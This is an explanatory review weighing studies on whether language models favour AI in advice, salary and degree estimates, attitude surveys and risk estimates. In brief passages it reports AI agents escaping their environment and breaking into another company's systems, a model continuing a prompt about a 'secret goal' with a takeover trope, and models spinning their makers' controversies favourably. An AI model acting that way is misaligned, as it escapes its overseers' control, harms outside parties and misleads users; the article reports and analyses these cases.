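# Do Language Models Lean Pro-AI? Weighing the Conflicting Evidence

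## What counts as leaning pro-AI

Large language models are computer programs that write text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People ask these chatbots what to study, where to invest and whom to trust, and some of these questions involve artificial intelligence (AI) itself. Since about 2024, researchers have tested whether the models' answers favour AI by recommending it too readily, overstating its financial rewards, or rating it more warmly than people do.

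The results conflict. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models for top-five lists of advice, such as the best sectors to invest in. AI appeared in roughly three quarters of the lists, nearly always in first place. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 10%. A human adviser who gave both answers would be recommending a technology that they believed had a one-in-ten chance of ending or disempowering humanity. Both studies used models available in 2026, so the conflict does not come from comparing old models with new ones.

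### How a model comes by its answers

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a vast quantity of books, articles and web pages and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of attempts to apply psychological tests to models, write this as

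P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ)

where xₜ is the token at position t, x₍<ₜ₎ is all the text before it, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To write, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and starts again. At this stage everything a model can produce about AI, from sales copy to prophecies of doom, rests on patterns in that text.

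Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting its parameters to make the replies they want more probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the resulting model to an author writing a character. In their account, the model learns many possible characters in pretraining, post-training refines one of them, the assistant persona, and the user is in effect talking to that character. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, the character who answers questions about AI is by default an AI.

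A system prompt can change the character. It contains instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, usually from the company whose product they are using. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to make three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. The roles differed mainly along one dimension, with assistant-like characters at one end and fantastical ones at the other, and the default persona was close to the assistant end. Lu and colleagues concluded that post-training ties a model only loosely to this persona. Conversations about the model's own workings, or with distressed users, could move the model away from it. Neither Kauk nor Trabelsi and colleagues gave the models a role to play, so the two results above describe the default character.

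### Six behaviours that people call a lean

Researchers have measured at least six different things under the heading of a pro-AI lean.

- AI prominence is how often and how early AI appears in a model's answers when the question does not mention it.
- Inflated estimates are figures, such as salaries or numbers of graduates, that come out higher for AI, relative to the truth, than for similar cases outside AI.
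- A stated attitude is the answer a model gives to a direct question about what it thinks of AI. Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025), in *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, for instance, gave seven models and three groups of people a questionnaire about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with human-like ability across many fields. The models' answers were the warmer ones.
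- A risk estimate is the probability a model gives for human extinction or lasting disempowerment caused by AI.
- Trust in algorithms comes into play when a model must weigh a program's judgement against a person's. Psychologists speak of algorithm aversion when someone trusts an algorithm less than a human whose performance is the same, and of algorithm appreciation when someone trusts it more.
- Preference for AI work takes two forms. A model may pick AI-written text without any label to say who wrote it, or its rating of a text may change when only the named author changes. The second is the label effect.

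A model can favour AI on one of these and disfavour it on another. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 to rate their trust in experts and in algorithms. Every model gave the experts the higher average rating. The researchers then showed the same models the track records of one expert and one algorithm and asked them to bet on the better predictor. The expert was stronger in half the trials, but the models as a group bet on the algorithm more often.

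Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) found in *AI AI Bias* that when no author was named, models tended to choose products whose descriptions a model had written. Haverals and Martin (2025) found no such preference for unlabelled literary passages in *The human-authorship halo*. When they added labels, models marked down the passages labelled as AI-written, and did so more harshly than human readers.

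What a model says can also differ from what it does on subjects other than AI. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes models that expressed a positive opinion of atheism but tended to shift posts on atheism against it when asked to improve the writing. A model's favorable answer to a survey question about AI is therefore weak evidence about its advice or edits.

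People are mixed in this way too. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a survey of 2,002 British adults, in which 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks. These shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of the sample must have felt both.

Favouring AI is different from thinking it safe. Someone can consistently buy shares in AI companies and fear an AI catastrophe, because expecting AI to become very powerful is a reason for both. The same expectation could lead a model to list AI as the best field to study and put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Prominence is especially weak evidence of approval, since AI might also appear near the top of a list of the gravest threats to humanity.

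### The answer minus a reference point

To say that an answer leans, one has to say what it leans away from. A pro-AI lean can be defined as

lean = s × (model's answer − reference point)

with s = +1 where a higher number is kinder to AI, as with pay, and s = −1 where a lower number is, as with risk. A positive result is then always favourable to AI. The departure must also be systematic, which means that it persists over many questions and rewordings. The reference point may be a recorded fact, a survey of the public or of experts, or the same question about another technology. Psychologists do much the same when they compare a person's raw test score with those of a representative sample, which they call the norm group.

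The same models can lean for or against AI relative to the same researchers on the same question, depending on whether the comparison uses medians or means. Kauk took the question about extinction or disempowerment word for word from a larger survey of AI researchers, 1,321 of whom had answered it. The researchers' median answer was 5% and the models' was 10%, which gives a lean of −5 percentage points, meaning the models put the risk higher than the typical researcher did. But the researchers' mean was 16.2% and the models' was 10.2%, which gives a lean of +6 points in AI's favour. The results differ because the researchers' answers were very spread out (the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%), and the highest answers pull their mean far above their median.

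Users of the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with about 3 points of that from AI, according to a revised text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Compared with these forecasts, the models' estimates are again more pessimistic, by about 7 points. Part of that gap must come from differences between the questions, because Kauk's had no deadline and counted disempowerment as well as extinction.

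### What each reference can show

Recorded facts are the firmest reference because they can show that an answer is wrong, not just unusual. But a model that guesses $165,000 for an AI job paying $150,000, an error of +10%, doesn't lean towards AI if it also guesses 10% too high for comparable jobs outside AI. It overestimates pay in general. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore subtracted the average error on matched non-AI jobs from the average error on AI jobs. A larger drawback is that records cover only what has already happened, so they can't establish the probability of extinction or how often AI should appear in a list of good careers. Trabelsi and colleagues had no benchmark for the right number of AI recommendations, so they report that result as prominence and use the word "bias" only for their numerical estimates.

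Comparing a model's answers with a survey of the public shows whether users are hearing a view of AI warmer or colder than their own, but not which view is correct. Public opinion also changes. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked US adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. By June 2026, the "more concerned" share had risen from 37% to 52%, and the "more excited" share had fallen from 18% to 9%. Pew puts the margin of error at 1.8 points for the latest round of 3,488 respondents, so sampling error cannot explain the change. A model whose answers exactly matched public opinion in 2021 would count as pro-AI compared with the public in 2026, even if it still gave the same answers.

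Experts know more about AI than the public and are far more hopeful about it. In a 2024 Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A model that gave the hopeful answer 40% of the time would be 23 points above the public and 16 below the experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with 212 members of the public and found that the groups differed on every statement. For example, 31% of the practitioners but 4% of the public thought companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted work without consent. Loakman and Lin note that practitioners also have a possible conflict of interest, since their pay and careers may gain from looser rules. The sample was small and recruited largely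 through mailing lists and social media, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the direction of the difference.

Expert answers also depend on the wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the researcher survey that Kauk used, the share of respondents who saw a greater than 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on which of three similar questions they received. A fair comparison has to give the model the same version that the experts saw.

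Asking a model the same question about another technology, such as gene editing or nuclear power, tests whether it favours AI in particular or anything modern and technical, a distinction the other reference points miss. Trabelsi and colleagues came close to this when they compared estimates for AI degree programmes with estimates for related computing programmes. The method shows that a model treats two things differently, but not that the difference is a mistake, because one technology may really be growing faster or be more dangerous.

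Laurito and colleagues show how much a finding of bias depends on what the models' choices are compared with. The models they tested tended to prefer AI-written text for both product descriptions and scientific abstracts. The researchers then had people make the same choices without knowing who or what had written each text. People mostly preferred the human-written product descriptions, so the researchers called the models' preference there a bias. For the abstracts, people also favoured the versions by GPT-4, the stronger of the two models that had written them. The AI versions may have been better, and the researchers did not settle whether the models' preference for them was a bias.

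### Outputs, beliefs and intentions

None of these measurements establishes what a model believes. Ye and colleagues treat an attitude in a model as a regular pattern in its responses and make no claim about a mental state behind it, and Kauk writes that "model outputs are not beliefs". Answers also vary when the same question is repeated. In Kauk's data, differences between models and their settings account for only about 54% of the variation among single answers, and the rest is noise from one run to the next. Averaging five runs raises the figure to 85%. A model may also be repeating an average of expert opinion rather than weighing the risk for itself. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and the training text may have included the survey question and its published results.

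This does not prove that models have no beliefs, and Kauk leaves open whether newer models draw on some knowledge of their own abilities. Measuring a lean doesn't require settling the matter, because an inflated salary figure misleads a student whether or not the model believes it.

A model can lean pro-AI without anyone having intended it. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that bias is an unavoidable result of how developers design current models. Marks and colleagues give an example of an unplanned trait. They began a reply on behalf of Claude Opus 4 with a line about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal from stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal, and think the model drew on the AI characters in its pretraining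 text. Anthropic, which makes Claude, likewise says that AI assistants behave in human-like ways by default, without developers having to work to instil this.

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that a lean towards AI could come from public writing that links AI with growth and promise, system prompts that tell the model it is an AI assistant, or human feedback that rewards ambitious or agreeable answers. They did not test these explanations in their experiments. Bojić and colleagues raise the possibility of a conflict of interest, since some organisations that use language models are also trying to build AGI. That is a possible motive, but not evidence that anyone acted on it. Deliberate promotion would also be a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because a company that wanted its models to sell AI would be unlikely to train them to mark down writing labelled as AI-generated or to put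 the chance of catastrophe at one in ten.

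## Advice and numerical estimates that favour AI

The most detailed evidence that language models promote AI comes from a study that Trabelsi and colleagues published in January 2026 and substantially revised that October. The January version covered 17 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used lists of recommendations, salary estimates and a probe of the models' internal representations. The October version covers 11 models, most of them newer, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It repeats the lists and salary estimates, adds an experiment in which only a job's title changes, and replaces the probe with estimates of how many degrees and other credentials colleges award. Only Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B appear in both versions, so the revision is also a partial replication on new models, though by the same team.

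### AI in top-five lists

The recommendation experiment uses 100 prompts that imitate the questions people ask a chatbot before making a decision. None of them mentions AI. Investments, study, careers and start-ups have 25 prompts each, covering five topics in five wordings. The career topics are industries, job roles, career paths, professions and types of jobs, and one of the prompts is "What are the top 5 career paths right now?"

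In the October version, AI appeared in 75% of the lists, at an average position of 1.23. Second place is a full position below first, so at most 23% of the lists that included AI could have ranked it second or lower. AI therefore came first in at least 77% of those lists, or at least 58% of all lists.

In January, proprietary models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) named AI almost every time in several domains, but in only 70% of the investment lists, at an average position of 1.54. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Two of the five investment questions asked about portfolio strategies and asset classes, such as shares, bonds or property, where AI hardly belongs. The other three asked about sectors, themes and long-term investments. Even if AI had appeared in every answer to those three, that would account for only 60% of the investment lists, so it must also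 have appeared in at least a quarter of the lists of asset classes and portfolio strategies. By contrast, two of the start-up questions asked for software ideas and for ideas for software sold by subscription, and in 2026 it would be odd to answer either without mentioning AI.

In January, Trabelsi and colleagues called all of this bias. They argued that a model weighing the options would not name AI so uniformly, and that the models were far less cautious about AI as an investment than experts such as the International Monetary Fund. By October they were calling it "prominence" because they lacked a benchmark, and the later term is better. Someone who thought AI was the best field to study would also give the same answer to all 25 study questions, so uniformity alone doesn't show a mistake. A person can also think AI shares are overpriced and still count AI among the five leading sectors.

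The researchers' January runs could also make a mild preference look rigid, because they used greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random according to the probabilities. If a model gives AI a 30% chance of opening a list and no rival more than 20%, greedy decoding puts AI first every time, while an ordinary chatbot, which does draw at random, would put it first in about three lists out of ten.

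### Superlatives and "right now"

All 100 prompts combine a superlative with a reference to the present, in one of five wordings: the "top" options "right now", the "best" ones "currently", the "leading" ones "at the moment", the "strongest" ones "these days" and the "most promising" ones "at present". Both features could make AI appear more often, because "right now" may draw answers about whatever is in the news and "most promising" may draw answers about whatever people expect to grow. A student who asks what would suit them, and mentions that they love animals and dread mathematics, is asking a different question.

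Every prompt contains both a superlative and a time expression, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributes. Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations, where they cite an anonymous study on the role of superlatives and "now", *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, which does not appear to be public. Measuring the effect would take four sets of prompts: with both, with only the superlative, with only the time expression, and with neither. The 75% describes how models answer questions about what is best at the moment, and it may be too high for advice in general.

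### Is AI favoured or just close at hand?

AI could top so many lists because models rate it highly, or because it is the first example that comes up whenever the subject is a field or an industry. The probe in the January version is relevant to this question.

A language model represents each piece of text internally as a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts that it treats as similar tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

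cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It equals 1 when the vectors u and v point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Trabelsi and colleagues used 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to compute the similarity between the names of 14 academic fields and 30 short phrases. Ten phrases were positive (such as "The leading academic discipline"), ten were negative ("The most useless course of study"), and ten were neutral ("A field of study"). For each model, they then ranked the fields from nearest to farthest.

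"Artificial Intelligence" was the nearest field to all three kinds of phrase. Its average rank was 1.75 for positive phrases, 1.92 for neutral ones and 1.58 for negative ones, so it was, if anything, slightly nearer to the negative phrases. A model biased in favour of AI should have placed it near the positive phrases and far from negative ones such as "the most pathetic academic field". Trabelsi and colleagues concluded that such a bias could not easily explain the result. They suggested that AI serves as a default example of a "field", which would make it more likely to appear in a list whatever the list was about.

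The rest of the ranking gives reason to doubt even that. Earth Science came second for the positive, negative and neutral phrases, and the gap between it and AI could be due to chance for the positive phrases (p = 0.08) and the neutral ones (p = 0.14). Physics came last every time. Few people would guess that Earth Science is the second most typical academic field and physics the least. The number of words in a field's name fits the rankings better. In all three, the six fields with two-word names, such as Computer Science and Civil Engineering, were nearer to the phrases than the eight with one-word names. A random order would put those six first about once in 3,003 tries. All the phrases were several words long, so the probe may have picked up the form of a field's name as much as its meaning. Repeating it with "physical science" in place of "physics" would be an easy check.

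The researchers could also probe only open-weight models. In the January version, these models showed a weaker pro-AI lean than the proprietary ones in both the lists and the salary estimates, so the probe did not cover the models in which the behaviour it was meant to explain was strongest. The October version omits the probe.

### Salary estimates

The salary experiment, unlike the lists, has recorded figures for comparison. These come from applications for the H-1B visa, which lets US employers hire foreign professionals. An employer must file an application with the Department of Labor before hiring such a worker, and the department publishes the data.

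Comparing AI jobs with jobs in general would be useless, because AI jobs cluster in well-paid occupations and expensive cities. So in January Trabelsi and colleagues sorted the jobs into blocks that shared an occupation code, a US state, an industry code and full-time or part-time status. They kept only blocks containing both AI and non-AI titles and drew 1,000 titles of each kind from 385 of these blocks. To stop a few large blocks from dominating, they counted at most ten AI and ten non-AI titles per block and weighted each block by the square root of its count. A block with fifty titles of each kind had a weight of √20, or about 4.5, while a block with one of each had a weight of √2, or about 1.4. Each model received the title, occupation, city and state, industry and number of positions, and had to reply with only a whole number of dollars.

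The error on each job keeps its sign:

error = 100 × (estimate − recorded wage) / recorded wage

Because the errors keep their sign, overestimates and underestimates cancel in the average. A model that is 10% too high on one job and 10% too low on the next has an average error of zero, so an average well above zero means that the model's overestimates outweigh its underestimates. In the October version, the average error was +11.0% for AI jobs and +3.5% for the matched jobs outside AI, so the models overestimated AI jobs by 7.5 percentage points more.

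The researchers used a small Qwen model to decide which job titles counted as AI. In January they instructed it to accept "Machine Learning Engineer" and reject "Senior Data Scientist". For the October version, a human expert judged 200 of the titles without seeing the model's labels, the wages or the estimates, and agreed with the model on 190. In nine of the ten disagreements, the model had counted the title as AI and the expert had not. Such mistakes mix ordinary jobs into the AI group, which would tend to shrink the gap, so they don't explain it.

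Matched jobs can still differ in ways the blocks don't account for. The title swap avoids this problem by changing only the title. When the researchers gave the models the details of a job outside AI under the title of the matching AI job, the estimates rose by 10.17% on average.

Some of that rise could be justified, because the AI jobs did have higher recorded wages than their matches, by 2.66%. To find the part that the records don't support, one divides the rise in the estimate by the rise in the records:

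1.1017 / 1.0266 ≈ 1.073

This is an excess of about 7.3%. If a model estimates that a job pays $120,000 under its ordinary title, it would estimate $132,204 under the new one. An increase in line with the recorded wages would give $123,192, so the excess is $9,012. The matched comparison gives almost the same result (1.110 / 1.035 ≈ 1.072). But both calculations rely on the same recorded wages, so a fault in those would distort both in the same way.

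### What a prevailing wage leaves out

The data have a fault, or at least a serious limitation, because the recorded figure is the "prevailing wage", which is a legal minimum and not what the worker earns. The Department of Labor's *Prevailing Wages* page defines it as the average pay of similarly employed workers in a specific occupation and area. An H-1B employer must pay the higher of that average and the wage it pays its own workers with similar skills and qualifications.

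The Code of Federal Regulations, in *What is the first LCA requirement, regarding wages?*, defines "similarly employed" as having substantially comparable jobs in the same occupational classification and area. The classification is based on occupation, not job title. The department sets four wage levels within each occupation, which depend on experience, education and supervision, according to its proposed rule *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026). So if a machine learning engineer and an ordinary software engineer share an occupation code, a place and a level, the department's survey gives them the same prevailing wage, even if employers pay one of them far more.

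When the figures come from the department's survey, any difference between an AI job and its match has to come from something like the level, the exact location or the filing date. Employers may also use a private wage survey, which could draw finer distinctions. Either way, 2.66% is not a good estimate of the premium employers pay for AI skills. It could easily be too low, because a premium within an occupation shows up in actual pay, not in the legal minimum.

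How much this matters depends on how much more employers really pay for the AI title. If they paid 6% more, the excess would fall from 7.3% to 3.9%. At 10.17% it would disappear, and at 15% the models would be underestimating AI pay by about 4%. A fairer test would compare the estimates with the wage the employer offers, which the H-1B application also records.

The minimum also tends to be below market pay. Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, reports in *The Impact of Higher Prevailing Wages on the H-1B Visa Lottery* (2026) that the four wage levels are at about the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles of local pay in the occupation. According to the Department of Labor, 63% of the applications it certified in the 2024 financial year were at the two lowest levels. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, has calculated that for computer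 occupations those two levels are on average 17% to 34% below the local median. If a job's prevailing wage was 17% below the median, a model that correctly guessed the median would be scored as overestimating by 20%. Subtracting the error on matched jobs removes this problem only if the AI jobs and their matches have a similar mix of wage levels, and the blocks in the January version did not include wage level.

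The thresholds are also a policy choice. In March 2026 the department proposed raising them to about the 34th, 52nd, 70th and 88th percentiles. Under that rule, many of the same salary estimates for the same jobs would no longer count as overestimates.

The title swap shows that the words "machine learning" or "AI" in a job title are enough to raise a model's estimate by about a tenth. It is unclear whether the higher estimate is a mistake. It could lead a job seeker to expect too much, or it could reflect something true about the market that the visa records leave out.

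### Estimates of degrees and other credentials

In the October version's new experiment, the researchers avoid the wage problem by asking how many degrees, certificates and other awards a programme gave in a year, which colleges simply count. They paired 304 observations of AI programmes at US institutions with 304 of other computing programmes. Each observation covers one programme in one year between 2022 and 2024. Of the comparisons, 76 were with cybersecurity programmes, 47 with general computer and information sciences, and 42 with computer science.

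Each model received the programme's title and description, the type of award, the state and region, and the institution's size and type, but not the institution's name. It also received the previous year's number of awards where a record existed. A model could therefore do reasonably well by repeating that number, and an overestimate is mostly an overestimate of growth. All 6,688 answers were usable.

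An ordinary percentage error fails here because 209 of the 608 true counts are zero, and one cannot divide by zero. Trabelsi and colleagues instead used the logarithm of a ratio, adjusted so that zeros cause no trouble. Such a measure has the form

error = ln[(estimate + c) / (count + c)]

where c is a small positive constant. They compared the average error on AI programmes with the average error on matched programmes, while adjusting for the previous year's awards. A difference of d between the two averages means that the ratio of estimate to count is higher for AI by a factor of eᵈ. They found d ≈ 0.25, and e⁰·²⁵ is about 1.28, which is where the headline figure of 28% comes from. The figure is relative. If the estimates for ordinary computing programmes ran 10% too high, those for AI programmes would run about 41% too high, because 1.10 × 1.28 is 1.41.

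The researchers also repeated the analysis on narrower sets of programmes.

| Comparison | Observations | Extra overestimate for AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matched programmes | 608 | 28.5% | 12.8% to 46.3% |
| Only programmes with a record from the previous year | 462 | 14.6% | 0.3% to 30.9% |
| AI and other programmes at the same institution | 116 | 32.6% | 0.2% to 75.3% |
| AI against general computing | 270 | 37.0% | 13.7% to 65.0% |
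| AI against computer science only | 84 | 38.9% | 5.3% to 83.3% |
| 2022 only | 146 | 17.7% | −10.0% to 53.9% |
| 2023 only | 194 | 7.7% | −11.4% to 30.8% |
| 2024 only | 268 | 54.5% | 26.6% to 88.5% |

New programmes may inflate the effect. A degree that opened last autumn has no graduates yet, and since no estimate can be below zero, any error must be an overestimate. Taking logarithms magnifies errors on such small counts. With c = 1, guessing 3 awards when the count is 0 gives a ratio of 4, while guessing 103 when the count is 100 gives a ratio of 1.03. Matching programmes with similar records from the previous year helps, but restricting the analysis to programmes that have such a record still halves the effect, to 14.6%, with an interval that only just excludes zero. Trabelsi and colleagues accept that the effect is this large partly because AI programmes are new.

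Even a model with no lean could produce some of what remains. Suppose a programme is equally likely to award 0 degrees or 10, so a sensible guess is the average, 5. With c = 1, that guess scores ln(6/1) = 1.79 when the count is 0 and ln(6/11) = −0.61 when it is 10. The mean score is +0.59, an apparent overestimate of 81%, even though the guess is right on average. If AI programmes are less predictable than their neighbours, even after their first year, this effect would make the models look biased towards AI. Comparing total predicted awards with total actual awards would show whether this has happened, because three extra predicted awards add the same amount to the total whatever the size of the programme.

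The models also differed widely. All 11 estimates were positive, but only six had intervals that excluded zero. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest effect, at 92%, followed by Mistral Medium 3.5 at 74% and Llama 3.3 70B at 55%. The median model's effect was 22%, and leaving out the top two lowers the combined figure from 28% to 19%. The January finding that proprietary models lean further than open ones does not carry over to this task. Despite Claude Sonnet 5's large effect, three other proprietary models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, had effects between 9% and 13%, none distinguishable from zero. A student asking about the growth of AI degrees may therefore get a much more optimistic answer from one chatbot than from another.

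General enthusiasm for technology cannot explain these differences, because the comparison programmes are also in computing. Nor can it explain the salary differences, because each AI job is matched with another in the same occupation. The lists are less informative. They place AI ahead of other technologies, but a model could do that simply because it favours whatever is newest. That explanation is somewhat less likely for the credentials, because cybersecurity, the most common comparison subject, is also fashionable. A stronger test would compare AI with an unrelated subject that is equally new and widely discussed, but none of the experiments does this.

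## Survey answers about AI and its regulation

A model can put AI at the top of a list without approving of it, so some researchers have asked models for their opinions directly, using psychology-style questionnaires. Models from 2023 answered clearly more favorably toward AI than people who took the same questionnaire. There is much less evidence on current models, and most of it concerns AI policy.

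### How to survey a language model

Most attitude questionnaires use a Likert scale, on which the respondent picks a number, for example from 1 ("very unexcited") to 5 ("very excited"). To survey a model, researchers put the question and the scale in the prompt and tell the model to reply with a single whole number.

Researchers also have to decide whose opinion to ask for. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses two prompts, one for how a typical human would answer and one for the model's answer as a language model. The first tests what the model has learned about people, so only answers to the second are the model's stated attitudes.

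Good questionnaires mix favourable and unfavourable statements. Someone who likes AI should agree that it will improve medicine and disagree that it will make people lonelier. Before averaging, researchers therefore reverse the answers to unfavourable statements:

reversed answer = 6 − answer

Including unfavourable statements and reversing their scores also guards against a respondent who agrees with everything. A model that always answers 4 would score 4.0 on a questionnaire with only favourable statements and appear enthusiastic about AI. If half the statements were unfavourable, its answers to those would be reversed to 2, and its average would be a neutral 3.0.

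Researchers also need to ask each question several times, because answers vary from run to run. They need to put the same questions to people as well, so that they can compare the models' answers with human ones.

### Seven models and 337 people

Bojić and colleagues wrote 39 questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), on topics including excitement, trust, safety, jobs, privacy, inequality, loneliness and the chance that AGI would come to dominate people. They put the questions to seven models on three consecutive days, starting on 29 December 2023. They used the same wording and default settings each time, entered each question separately and gave the models no feedback.

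They report the change over the three days in points on the summed score, whose maximum is 39 × 5 = 195. Dividing the change by 39 converts it to the same 1-to-5 scale as the averages.

| Respondents | Average (1 to 5) | Change over three days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.12 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.11 | 0.05 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 3.96 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.78 | 0.18 |
| PPLX-70B-Chat | 3.55 | 0.41 |
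| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 3.52 | 0.10 |
| Bard | 3.32 | 0.31 |
| International futurist community (71 people) | 3.09 | not measured |
| Serbian university network, mostly men (134 people) | 3.07 | not measured |
| Serbian university network, mostly women (132 people) | 2.75 | not measured |

The models averaged 3.77 and the three human samples 2.97. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, gave the least favorable answers of the models but still scored above the most favorable human sample. Its lead over that sample was only 0.23, less than the change in its score over the three days. GPT-4's lead was about four times the change in its score.

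The human samples were far from representative of people in general. In both university samples the largest age group was 18 to 24. The futurists were older, and most had a doctorate or another higher degree. Serbia was the most common country in all three samples. The questionnaire was translated into Serbian for human respondents, while the models answered in English, so some of the gap could come from the translation.

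The scoring also raises doubt because Bojić and colleagues describe the topics of their questions but do not print the questions or say whether they reversed the scores for those unfavourable to AI. If they did not reverse them, a model that agreed with warnings about AGI would have gained points for enthusiasm. The recordings and data are public, so other researchers could check this.

### Did the companies intend it?

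GPT-4 had the highest score, and its maker, OpenAI, says it aims to build AGI that benefits everyone. Bojić and colleagues contrast it with Mixtral, an open model with one of the lowest scores, and see the difference as a possible sign of the conflict of interest they warn about. They add that GPT-4's high score "could be unintentional", a by-product of the training data. Bojić later wrote in *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* that the study "did not demonstrate deliberate manipulation".

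The scores give little support even to the weaker idea that commercial models were warmer toward AI than open ones. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard average 3.74, while the open models Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2 and Mixtral average 3.86. Mistral-7B scored almost the same as GPT-4. Mistral-7B and Mixtral come from the same company, yet their scores differ by 0.59, a large part of the 0.80 range across all seven models. Bard scored lowest, although Google was also pursuing AGI.

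*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) provides better evidence that a company's interests can affect its models. It reports that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tend to discuss their own makers' controversies more favourably than those of other companies. The effect is too subtle to notice in ordinary conversations and took large statistical tests to find. However, favouring one AI company over its rivals is not the same as favouring AI in general, and the finding does not show that anyone trained the models to favour their makers.

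### What newer models answer about policy

The journal version of Bojić and colleagues' study came out in April 2026, but the seven models it tested are long out of date. No one appears to have published a repeat of the questionnaire on models from 2025 or 2026. Bojić has a follow-up under review that compares models with people on a wider range of values.

A few informal tests have examined newer models' views on AI policy. The AI vendor Opper asked six models whether developers should be allowed to build AI without regulation. Five rejected the idea, including Claude Opus 4.6, which argued that AI needs the same kind of guardrails as aviation or medicine. Grok 4.1 Fast supported it, arguing that rules would stifle innovation and protect the leading companies. Six models are too few to generalise from, and a single answer from each does not show whether it would answer the same way again.

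Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* asked 50 models how high a risk of existential catastrophe would justify stopping AI development worldwide. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview chose 1% to 10%. Another answer was 0.1% to 1%, on the grounds that even a 1-in-100 chance was an unacceptable gamble.

The median model in Kauk's study put the risk at 10%, so a model that gives both that estimate and either of these thresholds should already support a pause. Asking the same models for their risk estimate, their threshold and their view of an immediate pause would show whether their answers are consistent.

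Gemini and ChatGPT both declined to sign a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, until there is agreement that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the statement in October 2025, and IBTimes UK asked the two chatbots whether they would sign. Their refusals are weak evidence that they oppose the ban, since a chatbot may decline to sign any petition because it is not a person. It would be better to ask them whether governments should adopt the ban, with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

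There are good survey data on what people think about copyright but, apparently, no published study of how models answer. Loakman and Lin found that 90% of the public and 64% of AI practitioners opposed letting companies train on copyrighted work without consent. Asking models the same question would be a useful test, because a model that favoured such training would be closer to the AI companies' position than most people in either group. Bojić and colleagues asked models about jobs, but their article gives only averages over all 39 questions. A model could have predicted heavy job losses and still scored well above 3 because of its answers about medicine and science.

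### Favouring AI and wanting it regulated

A language model can support AI regulation and still lean pro-AI. Measuring a lean requires knowing which answer is more favorable to AI, and for regulation this is unclear. Someone may want safety rules because they dislike AI, or because they want it to succeed and fear that a disaster would turn people against it.

Some people building AI hold the second view, or something close to it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes growing alarm inside AI companies. OpenAI paused parts of its development of advanced models after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Few people would call OpenAI anti-AI, yet Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". People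 can also oppose a pause for reasons unrelated to AI's merits. The Trump administration, for example, argues that the United States cannot stop because China won't.

Among the European public, too, support for regulation reflects more than how people feel about AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a statistical model of how survey answers depend on one another and found that support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought the existing rules were adequate. Two people could be equally hopeful about AI and disagree about a new law because only one of them thought the present law was enough. To interpret a language model's support for regulation, one would need to know what information about existing rules its answer is based on, and that information may be months or years old.

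A model's general politics might also affect its answer. Ye and colleagues cite several studies that found a left-libertarian orientation in major chatbots. Left-wing views might lead a model to favour regulating large companies of any kind, while libertarian views might lead it to oppose this. Asking the same questions about another technology would help to separate the effect of these politics from the model's view of AI.

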